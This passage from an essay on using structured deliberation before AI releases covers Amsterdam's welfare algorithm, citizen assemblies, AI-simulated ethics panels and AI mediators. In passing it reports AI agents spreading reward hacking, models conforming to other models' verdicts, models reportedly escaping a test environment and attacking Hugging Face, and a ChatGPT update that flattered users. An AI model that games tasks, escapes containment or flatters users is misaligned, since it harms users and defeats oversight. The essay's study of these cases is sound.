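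On existential risk, two thirds of the basic disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and 11% concerned values. On jobs, 86% concerned causes or forecasts, and 7% concerned values. In the debate about AI companions, about a third of the disagreements concerned values. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubted that a relationship with a machine was as good as one with a person, but he did not contest evidence from Eugenia Kuyda, who develops AI companions, that the companions reduce loneliness. However, guests talked about values more often in this debate, and once Koçak and colleagues allowed for that, the greater role of values was not statistically significant.

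Many apparent opponents did not contradict each other. When the models compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about companionship, only 26% of the pairs were incompatible, compared with 82% for existential risk. Someone can believe both that AI companions comfort lonely people and that they make some people neglect their friends. A committee could check for this by asking whether one person could consistently hold both positions.

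The study probably understates value conflicts, because people often leave their values unspoken. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value statements from the rest of the argument. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but a plausible reconstruction can still be wrong about what a speaker cares about. The podcast guests also had no decision to make together. Two people may agree that extinction would be terrible but discover how differently they value safety only when they have to decide whether to delay a profitable product.

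Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their view that the existential risk debate is not mainly moral. The support is weak because the participants were forecasting a probability. Their values could affect how they read the evidence, but they were not asked how much risk they would accept or what they would give up to reduce it.

### When nobody changes their mind

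The adversarial collaboration did not bring the two groups together, but convergence would have been a poor measure of its success. Some of the movement in their views came from the news, and groups can also converge because members get tired or defer to someone senior. Researchers who have taken part in adversarial collaborations tend to describe subtler results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those who said it was complicated had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

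Misunderstanding was probably not the main problem, because by the end of the project each group could summarise the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group used. This is based on the researchers' own comparison of the summaries, and some participants still felt misunderstood. Even so, another round of explaining would be unlikely to close a gap of 20 percentage points.

The project only partly achieved its aim of finding what divided the groups. If the best crux would close 5% of the gap, most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that differences in worldview or motivated reasoning may be responsible. Release committees may do better, because many of their questions concern the next few months rather than the rest of the century, but the study did not test this.

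A disagreement about facts can look large and still not affect the decision. When the project asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median answer was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. One participant thought the policy response should be the same at 1% as at 25%, because both were far too high.

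## Who should take part, and who can speak for those who are absent?

A group can find only the disagreements that its members bring. The 22 people who spent two months arguing about AI risk included superforecasters and safety researchers, and a group of nurses or job seekers might have disagreed about something else. An organiser who wants to find conflicts before a deployment decision should therefore seek out the people the deployment could harm. Small random groups often include none of them, and other people are poor at guessing what they think. Drawing participants by lot does, however, make it harder to accuse the organiser of picking people to suit a conclusion.

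### What different participants notice

Experts know about constraints that others don't, such as the missing legal authority in the violet teaming workshop, but they may not think to question a goal that their whole profession shares. Staff know which tests the team skipped and what users complain about, but they may not feel free to say so.

People affected by a decision know the harm a mistake can do. Staff at a welfare office may see a needless investigation as a wasted afternoon, while the applicant goes without money until it ends. But affected people don't all want the same thing. If a hospital is considering a diagnostic system, they include patients it might misdiagnose and patients who would wait months longer without it. An organiser who invites only the first group won't hear from those whom the delay would harm.

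Citizens drawn by lot usually have little at stake, so they can weigh one group's loss against another's gain. But they depend on the organiser for much of what they learn. In a guide to public deliberation, the Federation of American Scientists warns that a biased choice of expert speakers can significantly affect the discussion, and that the sponsor and the venue also influence participants.

### The arithmetic of small groups

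Suppose 5% of a population has a serious objection to a product. The chance that none of 12 randomly chosen people has that objection is 0.95¹², or about 54%, so the chance that at least one does is about 46%.

The only person who holds a view may also keep quiet about it. The last column of the table assumes that each person with the objection has a 50% chance of voicing it.

| Size of random group | At least one person has the objection | At least two have it | Someone voices it |
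|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 46% | 12% | 26% |
| 40 | 87% | 60% | 64% |
| 100 | 99% | 96% | 92% |

A release committee could make sure it hears an objection by inviting two people who raised it about an earlier version. If it invited 12 random users instead, it would probably never hear the objection. The Federation of American Scientists calls the targeted approach purposive sampling, which means choosing people from the groups whose views the organiser wants.

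However, the group can't show how common a view is. If the organiser gives four of the 12 seats to opponents, a third of the group will oppose the product whatever the public thinks. A random group of 12 is hardly better, because each member makes up about 8% of it.

### Imagining and asking

Most of the people who played stakeholders in the Panalba study were management students, who had to imagine what a customer or supplier would want. Most people expect this to work. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) told 336 people about tests of how well people understand others, and 68% predicted that participants would do better if they tried to take the other person's perspective.

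Across 25 experiments, telling people to take another person's perspective made their judgements of that person slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, spotting lies and predicting a partner's tastes.

The last experiment compared imagining a partner's opinions with asking about them. It involved 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. In each couple, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale.

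| What the predictor did first | Exact predictions out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 |
| Wrote about a day in the partner's life, imagining it from the inside | 4.0 |
| Asked the partner about half of the statements | 6.4 or 7.4, depending on which half |
| Asked the partner about all of them | 8.6 |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant, but the errors of those who imagined were significantly larger on average. People who had asked were no more confident in their predictions than people who had not. A committee member who feels sure of what patients want may therefore have no better grounds than one who doesn't.

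Predictors who could ask questions had an easy task here, because they could ask about the statements they would have to predict. On statements they had not discussed, they did no better than people left to their own methods. A developer that has talked with a patients' group about AI in general has therefore learned little about how patients see a particular product. Imagining patients' views may still help a committee that would otherwise forget them. The experiments did not test this, because everyone in them was already thinking about the other person. The committee can use imagining to work out whom to ask.

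The same difficulty arises with real policy questions. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that would decide welfare claims faster but wrongly reject more of them. Claimants were less willing than others to accept it.

An earlier version, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), reports answers from 1,462 people in Britain, about half of them claimants. On a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI), claimants' answers averaged 5.7 points lower than non-claimants'. When non-claimants tried to answer as claimants would, their guesses were 4.2 points too high, allowing for only about a quarter of the difference. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were nearly right. Non-claimants who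 knew claimants, or had claimed other benefits themselves, were not measurably more accurate.

The researchers paid only three pence for each accurate guess, so a larger reward might have helped more. The gap between the groups is also small compared with the variation between individuals, so one claimant on a committee cannot speak for all the others.

A pooled average would mostly reflect the non-claimants' views. In the American sample, a fifth of people were claimants and the two groups differed by 5.9 points, so the overall average lies about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' view and 4.7 from the claimants'.

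### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Amsterdam asked welfare recipients about an AI system and then went ahead with it against their advice. The model, called Smart Check, used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, to select which welfare applications the city should investigate. An investigator could demand bank records or visit an applicant's home unannounced.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the city's welfare AI project. But after three meetings with city staff, the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients, advocates and others, asked in March 2022 for the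 experiment to stop.

The city's project history on openresearch.amsterdam lists the council's objections:

- Treating age and some other characteristics as signs of fraud was discriminatory.
- It was disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

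The city removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, which dealt with part of the first objection. Changing the variables could not answer the claim that the whole exercise was disproportionate, because that claim depended on how much intrusion the likely benefit justified. The city pointed out in its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, that staff would check each flagged application and make the final decision.

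Even deciding what counted as "biased" required a value judgement. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives error rates for the city's first model. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, which suggests bias against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch had done nothing that needed investigating, which suggests the opposite. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Welfare recipients can have a view on which kind of unfairness is worse without training in statistics.

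Engineers then adjusted the training data, and most of the difference between nationalities disappeared. But when the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than other applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one.

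The city's project history differs on this. It reports fewer false positives than under the old method and an inconclusive test for bias. The journalists published the figures behind their version, which makes it easier to check, but the city calculated those figures and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. In November 2023 the alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte.

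The pilot supported the council's warning about discrimination, but it could not settle the disagreement over proportionality, because even an accurate and unbiased model might have been too intrusive. Stopping the pilot also left applicants with caseworkers, and the city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet, a council member, said the council had always called the old system discriminatory too.

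Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, saying there was "too much emotion in that group". He may have been right that no redesign would have satisfied them. If so, the council had told the city before the pilot about a value conflict that more testing would not resolve. But the council could not tell the city how many of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients agreed with it.

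### Citizens drawn by lot

Other organisers have put questions about AI to randomly selected citizens. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* describes an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The Federal Statistical Office provided 7,000 random addresses, and 734 residents answered a survey. From those who were interested, the organisers chose 40 people who differed in canton, age, education and political interest. The group met for two weekends and made 20 proposals.

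Only about a tenth of the people invited appear to have answered, and the 40 participants also had to be willing to spend two weekends on AI. The people who came were therefore a less random group than the people invited. Choosing people with different levels of political interest corrects some of this bias. An outside association, Demoscan, ran the meetings, which partly addresses the concern that a centre for AI research might steer a discussion about AI.

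According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, 29 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington State, spent about 40 hours over three weekends in spring 2026 considering how the county administration should use AI. Even with perfectly random selection, a group of that size has a 23% chance of including no one who holds a view shared by 5% of residents.

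Proposals from such assemblies do not show whether anyone changed their mind. Comparing the Swiss proposals with the earlier survey wouldn't show this either, because the 40 participants were not typical of the 734 respondents. Measuring that requires a deliberative poll, like the one on AI agents. In its report on Meta's chatbot forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab stresses that some opinions did not shift and that these also count as considered judgements. They may be more useful for finding value conflicts than the opinions that shifted, unless the participants simply distrusted the evidence.

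### Rank, pay and confidentiality

Inviting people does not ensure that they speak. The Federation of American Scientists suggests including a "critical mass" of people from groups that organisers usually neglect, so that they feel comfortable speaking and each small discussion group includes some of them. Affected people can also meet on their own first and bring written objections to the joint meeting.

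Independence matters as well. Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. The municipality's official notice cites an evaluation that found the Participation Council was not working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025) provides for a new council with six to 12 members and an independent chair, and bars anyone who carries out welfare law for the city from joining. The city executive must explicitly weigh any advice that arrives on time, but it appoints the chair and recruits the first members. Members of the old council cannot return, which is meant to give other people a turn but also excludes those who had learned from Smart Check what to ask.

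Staff attend meetings on salary, while a claimant or a shift worker may lose income or have to pay for childcare. The Federation of American Scientists gives $75 a day as an example of what members of a citizens' jury could be paid. Its rough cost estimates run from $20,000 for a jury to $5.5 million for a citizens' assembly, so a small developer can probably afford only a jury. Participants may hesitate to criticise whoever pays them. The developer can reduce this problem by fixing the fee in advance and paying through another organisation.

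Secrecy is harder to deal with, because outsiders who sign a confidentiality agreement before seeing an unreleased model can't consult the people they are supposed to represent. Amsterdam's new council must involve claimants who are not members, which it could not do if its members had to keep the subject secret. A developer could compromise by keeping the technical details secret and letting representatives discuss the choice itself, such as whether faster decisions justify more wrongful refusals.

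### When the decision has already been made

Critics of public participation suspect that organisers use it to make a settled decision look legitimate. Amsterdam's case partly fits this. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, and felt that the council was "being informed" instead of being asked. The city replies that recipients' advice changed the model and that councillors later shared their concerns. Both accounts can be true, because recipients influenced which data the model used but not whether the city tested it on real applicants.

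Paris has tried to give participants more power. In an essay in *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues), Claudia Chwalisz describes how members of the city's permanent citizens' assembly met politicians and civil servants three times to turn 43 ideas on homelessness into 20 measures. The assembly approved the text unanimously, the city council passed it in July 2024, and the city committed to a review after a year. Chwalisz, who leads an organisation that promotes such assemblies, presents this as a way to keep officials from ignoring recommendations. A sceptic could reply that officials had three chances to talk citizens out of inconvenient ideas, and that only a record of why each idea disappeared would show whether they did so.

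An organiser can reduce much of the suspicion before the first meeting by saying which options are still open. If a company has already decided to release a product and wants advice only on safeguards, it should say so in the invitation so that people who oppose the release can decide whether to come.

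## Can AI systems play the participants or guide the discussion?

Developers have built AI systems to play the participants in a deliberation, to prepare real participants for it, and to summarise or mediate what they say. The evidence is most encouraging for preparation. In a randomised experiment, people who first spent seven minutes answering an AI system's questions had somewhat better discussions. A language model can simulate a panel of affected people in minutes, while recruiting real ones can take weeks. Simulated participants can suggest objections worth investigating, but their votes are poor evidence of what real people think.

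### A committee of personas

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, built a simulated ethics committee called ADEPT. In the test case, a group of English hospitals expects 58 patients to need a ventilator within 72 hours but has only 32 machines. The committee chooses between four rules:

- **Reassessment:** give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, check every 48 hours, and move a machine to someone else if a patient gets much worse.
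- **Lottery:** rank patients by their chance of survival and draw lots if some tie for the last machine, with an extra ticket for people from deprived areas and front-line health staff.
- **No withdrawal:** allocate each machine once and leave it in place unless treatment becomes futile.
- **Essential workers:** follow the reassessment rule, but give these workers extra points.

One language model, OpenAI's o3, writes the lines for all six members. A text file for each persona describes its moral principle, the questions it usually asks and the arguments it avoids. Each persona makes an opening statement, replies to the others and casts a secret vote with reasons. The software saves everything, so a reader can trace how each vote came about.

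Zohny ran two panels, which shared four personas and differed in the other two.

| Persona | Vote in first panel | Vote in second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | No withdrawal |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | Not on panel |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | Not on panel |
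| Legal adviser | Not on panel | Lottery |
| Deontologist | Not on panel | No withdrawal |

The lottery won by four votes to two both times, but with different supporters. In the first panel, the consequentialist persona calculated that reassessment would save six to nine more people. In the second, it also counted lawsuits, staff distress and lost public trust, and favoured the lottery. The nurse persona also switched, after the legal adviser objected that no English legal authority supported taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

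Zohny ran each panel only once, and the model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the new members may not be why the others' votes changed. Running the first panel 20 times would have shown how often the consequentialist persona switches its vote when the membership stays the same.

The arguments also need checking. The care ethicist persona cited real-sounding studies inaccurately, and the consequentialist persona gave new figures without showing any data. Supporters of the lottery praised it for not taking ventilators away from patients, but the rule as written does not mention withdrawal. Before voting, a real committee would have had to settle whether the rule allows it.

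### Minority reports on demand

A release committee may want a record of dissent more than a vote. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes DCI, a system designed to produce such a record. One AI agent defines the problem, a second explores options, a third challenges them and a fourth combines the results. The agents must label each contribution as one of 14 kinds of move, such as a proposal, a challenge or a change of position. The system then selects an option and records the remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the decision.

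Prakash compared DCI with simpler systems on 45 tasks, including software design and policy analysis. Another language model graded the answers. Tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, are a rough measure of cost.

| Average per task | Single agent | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, out of 10 | 8.84 | 8.24 |
| Risks listed | 10.5 | 4.3 |
| Objections listed | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Answers with a minority report | 0% | 98% |
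| Tokens used | 3,809 | 237,565 |

DCI used about 62 times as many tokens as a single agent and produced worse answers. Its minority reports are less impressive than they look, because its procedure requires one at the end of every session and the single agent apparently wasn't asked for one. A user could ask a single model for a minority report, but Prakash did not test this.

The structure did help on some tasks. On the 40 non-routine tasks, DCI scored 0.95 points higher than four agents debating freely. It also beat the single agent, by 9.56 to 9.25, on five hidden-profile tasks, which require pooling partial information. On routine tasks it scored only 5.39, partly because the agents generated artificial tensions in straightforward problems. This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding disagreement, since agents told to challenge one another may produce disagreements that no real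 person has.

### Roles that never meet

*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (Simons and Broniatowski, 2026) used simulated staff to test the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rather than to test a decision. GPT-5.5 played a senior executive, line executive, middle manager or AI system owner at a lender. The system was either a model that scores loan applicants or an AI assistant for the staff who assess them. Each case involved a problem, such as a poorly justified loan refusal or staff relying too heavily on the system.

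The four roles, two systems and three problems made 24 combinations, each answered five times, for a total of 120 answers. A language model scored them. All 120 showed that the simulated employee understood the problem and could turn the framework into suitable tasks, but only 57 also made that work useful to other levels of the organisation and connected it to someone with the authority to act. Of the 30 answers from each role, all 30 from senior executives did so, compared with 18 from line executives, six from middle managers and three from system owners.

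This result follows partly from the scoring, which gave credit for reaching someone who could change something, as executives can. Simons and Broniatowski accept that the result reflects executives' authority, not better reasoning, and they do not claim to predict how real employees would behave. The personas also never spoke to one another, so this was closer to a simulated questionnaire than a simulated meeting. A lender could still usefully ask its real staff who can pause the system if the person who notices a problem cannot, and how the person with that power would find out about the problem.

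### When the agents agree

When one model writes six personas, their opinions are not independent. Zohny acknowledges that the lottery may have won twice because the model tends to produce compromises that sound fair. Using different models may help a little. When Prakash mixed two companies' models in DCI, the system's average score on software design rose from 8.13 to 8.71, but that was on only five tasks, and the single agent had scored 8.73 on all ten.

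A model can also adopt the verdict of a different model that answered first. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had models decide who was at fault in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered at the same time, they agreed immediately in 66% of disputes. When Claude answered first and GPT could see its verdict, they agreed in the first round in nearly 90% of disputes. When GPT answered first, they did so in only 40%.

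GPT therefore tended to conform when the models took turns, but not when they answered simultaneously. In the simultaneous format, the models saw each other's reasons after answering, and GPT then changed its verdict in at most 3% of disputes, while Claude and Google's Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41%. When all three models took turns, they reached agreement in almost every dispute. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once, and newer models have replaced the ones they used, so the exact figures may not hold today. An organiser can guard against the effect of speaking order by collecting every model's answer before showing it the others', much as participants in the dilemma method write before they talk.

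Agreement can also be superficial. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal workings of AI agents that had given in to a unanimous majority. In three of four models, the researchers could still detect the premise behind the original answer in some agents that no longer stated it. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports too much agreement in a setting closer to a simulated committee. This may be a problem, since *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) finds that groups of agents gain less from discussion when they withhold disagreement.

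Agents also copy one another's conduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Sumer Vaid (November 2026) studied agents that rarely cheated when working alone and found that 94% of them cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. This evidence is about how agents complete tasks, so it does not show that they would adopt one another's moral opinions.

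### What a rehearsal is good for

The case for simulation is that it is cheap and repeatable. A committee that can meet a patients' group only once could run 20 simulated meetings beforehand, collect the objections, remove duplicates and check the facts. If a simulation raised a legal objection like the one about ventilators, the committee could ask a lawyer about it. The committee might also discover that an option is badly worded. A new facilitator could practise interrupting a simulated participant who talks too much, without taking up other people's time.

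None of this requires the personas to be accurate, because a question can be useful whatever its source. Accuracy matters once the committee treats a simulated patient's answer as a real patient's answer. The three simulations included no comparison between the personas and the people they represented. Human role-play has succeeded in forecasting decisions, but that is not evidence that the personas are accurate, because people played those roles.

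Zohny notes that personas state their theories more consistently than most people would, and that his deontologist may have been more rigid than a human negotiator. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, he asks who should decide whether a persona represents a view properly. A hospital's patients could help answer that, but a hospital that can reach them can also ask them about the decision directly. Personas also cannot report information the model was never given, such as what the night staff do when the computer system fails.

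A committee can find out how much its simulation misses by asking a real group for its objections, and how important each one is, before showing the group any simulated arguments. It can then check which of those objections the simulation also raised. If the most important ones are missing, the committee should be wary of using the simulation when it has no real group to check it against.

### Questions before the meeting

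An AI system can also help people think before they meet. In the experiment in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 1,173 people in the United States discussed one of three policies in groups of three. One policy was police use of live facial recognition.

Everyone first read a short briefing. Some participants then spent seven minutes with an AI system that asked about their views. Its instructions were to stay neutral, help people separate what they knew from what they assumed, and have them consider how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, alone, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The groups then talked by text.

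A language model scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the AI system scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups, so about 62% of them did better than the median control group. Only groups whose members disagreed at the start benefited from the AI system. Writing alone made no detectable difference to the discussion, and it left people with more extreme positions than the video did.

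This is good evidence that the questions changed how people talked, but the researchers used the same model, Google's Gemma 4, both to ask the questions and to score the discussions. Its scores may have favoured people who had picked up its way of arguing. The researchers compared them with a second model's scores and checked 108 messages by hand, which makes this bias less likely.

A higher discussion score also doesn't mean that a group found more conflicts, because the score rewarded efforts to build consensus. After AI-guided reflection, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale during the discussion, compared with 0.37 points in the control condition. An organiser who uses such a tool to prepare a release committee should therefore record members' positions before they start using it.

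*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype tool with a different aim. It is for disputes such as abortion, in which its developers think it is often unrealistic to expect people to meet in the middle. They follow the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued that people understand their own position better after facing a serious challenge to it, even if the challenge is wrong.

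The user chooses a topic and explains a belief, the reasons for it and how strongly they hold it. The system writes a summary for the user to correct. Before the argument begins, a separate AI agent creates an opponent with its own values and commitments, so that the opponent does not drift towards whatever the user says. During the argument, the system tries to establish whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which value should come first. At the end, it lists the points of agreement and disagreement.

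CONSIDER would suit an engineer who wants to test an objection before raising it with colleagues, but nobody has yet measured its effect on users. Sixteen experts who tried it at a seminar in February 2026 worried that people might treat the exchange as a contest, become more entrenched, or come to prefer arguing with a machine. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also warn that users might gradually replace their own wording of their values with the system's.

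### Does a common statement hide disagreement?

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Participants write their opinions. One model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each one. Participants then criticise a draft, and the system revises it.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 UK residents took part in the study in spring 2023 and rated the system's statements as clearer and fairer than those of human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% preferred the AI statements. The groups' views also moved closer together, and the revised statements included criticisms from the minority.

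But a system that searches for statements everyone will endorse may favour vague ones. Every member of a release committee could endorse "We should release the model when it is safe", even those who would never consider it safe. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

The problem comes from the goal the system is given, which a developer can change. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), by several of the researchers behind the Habermas Machine, suggests that common ground could include a statement of what the group agrees and disagrees on. For the committee, this might read, "We agree to release the model to hospitals, and we disagree about whether patients should use it without a doctor." That would show the person making the decision which question is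 still unsettled. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine with Pol.is, which groups people by how they vote on statements and so shows the pattern of disagreement instead of writing one text for everyone.

Later work gives more reasons for caution about AI summaries and facilitators. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models tend to under-represent minority positions when they summarise many comments. People who hold a minority view should therefore check the summary before it goes to the decision-maker. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities. Their average satisfaction was 4.5 both without a facilitator and with either of two kinds of AI facilitation, and they felt about equally well heard. Ratings that high left little room for improvement, and a harder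 dispute might have given a different result.

An AI system may be more useful when rank keeps people quiet. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) tested two ways to help junior members of a group. When the AI system posted its own counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalised. When it also reworded their private messages and posted them as its own, they could feel less safe and feel less ownership of what they had said. Senior members often discounted messages from the AI system. They might also discount anonymous doubts read out by a facilitator, although people may take a doubt more seriously when a human reads it. An ignored message can also leave the junior member feeling worse, so the chair should have to answer each one.

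### What people stop practising

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (2026) that deliberation also trains the people who do it. They list seven abilities, including examining one's own values, listening, and tolerating conflict, and compare them to muscles that weaken without use. People exercise these abilities when a tool asks them to put their own values into words, but they lose that exercise when the tool writes their contribution for them or a simulated stakeholder replaces their testimony about their own lives.

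They apply the same distinction to summaries. If a model turns a transcript into themes and presents them to the group as "what you said", participants may no longer recognise the result as their own. But if a facilitator reviews a first draft and the group then rewrites it, the group still reaches a shared judgement itself. They also think AI could usefully point out when a group is nearing consensus without having dealt with a strong objection.

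The paper comes from DemocracyNext, the organisation that Chwalisz leads, and presents part of this as a hypothesis. The reflection experiment cannot test that hypothesis, because each group met only once, straight after using the tool. A company whose release committee meets every month could learn more by removing the tool for one meeting and checking whether members still state their reasons and answer objections as well as they did with it.

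## How could an AI developer use these methods before a release?

OpenAI has described exercises in which its teams work through possible crises, and Google has run ethics workshops for its engineers for years. Neither company appears to have published an account of using such a session to decide on a release. The methods would fit into that decision fairly easily, since a group of eight could complete the main steps in an afternoon. Holding the session early enough is harder, and so is keeping an honest record, because opposing lawyers may later read it.

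### What developers are known to do

In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political fallout of an AI catastrophe. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* quotes OpenAI as saying that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" in preparedness exercises. The scenarios include a swarm of AI agents escaping from a test environment, according to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*. OpenAI had also joined a four-hour government exercise in June 2024, in which more than 50 experts practised sharing information about an attack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). These exercises prepare companies to respond to a disaster, but a company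 that does this well may still be bad at deciding what to release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a procedure for releases. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. The chief executive or a designee then decides. Leadership appoints the group's members and may decide without them, though the board can reverse the decision.

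OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. But the rules don't require a record of who disagreed or why, and the chair makes the final decision when one is needed. An evenly split group could therefore send leadership a single recommendation. The procedure also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so many contested products would never reach the group.

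The evidence that OpenAI follows its published procedure is mixed. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Critics told Fortune (2026) that a model already in use inside the company seemed to have reached "critical", the framework's highest danger level. At that level OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company did not answer Fortune's questions. However, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI slowed the release of an Astra model because it could not rule out that the model was at the critical level. The threshold therefore affected at least one release, although OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework.

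That month the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). By November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it was released to the public (OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

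OpenAI has a policy on raising concerns, which it had revised by January 2026. In it, OpenAI tells staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong", but asks them to report concerns about safety. It promises to protect them from retaliation and requires managers to pass serious issues on. Such a channel is valuable, but it works only when someone decides to use it. In a structured session, everyone is asked about their doubts, including people who think theirs are too small to report.

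### Google's workshops

Google's moral imagination workshops are the best-documented use of these methods at an AI developer. "Moral imagination" here means noticing that one's view of a decision is limited and imagining other views. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 70 workshops held between 2019 and 2025 with about 1,000 participants. Teams volunteer for the workshops, which take one or two days.

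The facilitators first interview whoever asked for the workshop and write a scenario about the future of that team's technology. Participants play users, regulators, affected communities or people who want to misuse the product. They then discuss which values are at stake and how they conflict. Finally, they write "Responsibility Objectives", such as a design change or an investigation, and add them to the team's ordinary planning documents.

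*Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) includes an exercise that other companies could copy. In the scenario, a company moves rain clouds to a country suffering from drought. Six weeks later, topsoil is washing away there, and farmers in a neighbouring country are losing their honeybees. Participants hold a mock public hearing, playing farmers, activists, journalists, the company's engineers and a United Nations spokesperson. In the debrief, the facilitator can ask participants whether they represented the people they played fairly.

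A release committee would probably run into some of the same problems the facilitators did. In one workshop, a senior manager presented ethical considerations as justifications for decisions he had already made. When the facilitators gave everyone time to think alone, he posted his thoughts in the shared chat. The facilitators then switched to collecting written answers before anyone spoke, and by the afternoon junior engineers were challenging him. Teams that worked well together sometimes had shallower discussions because they agreed too quickly. Commitments tended to be more superficial in groups of more than 20 than in groups of the recommended 8 to 16.

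Lange and colleagues did not formally evaluate the workshops' effects. Most of them worked for Google when they ran the programme, and they acknowledge that this could bias their judgement. They noticed that objectives in planning documents kept coming up in later project discussions, while workshops that ended in general talk usually had little visible effect afterwards. Writing objectives down plausibly helped, but the teams that did so may also have been the most committed ones.

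### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI has published an unusually frank account of a release in which it gave favourable measurements more weight than testers' doubts. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

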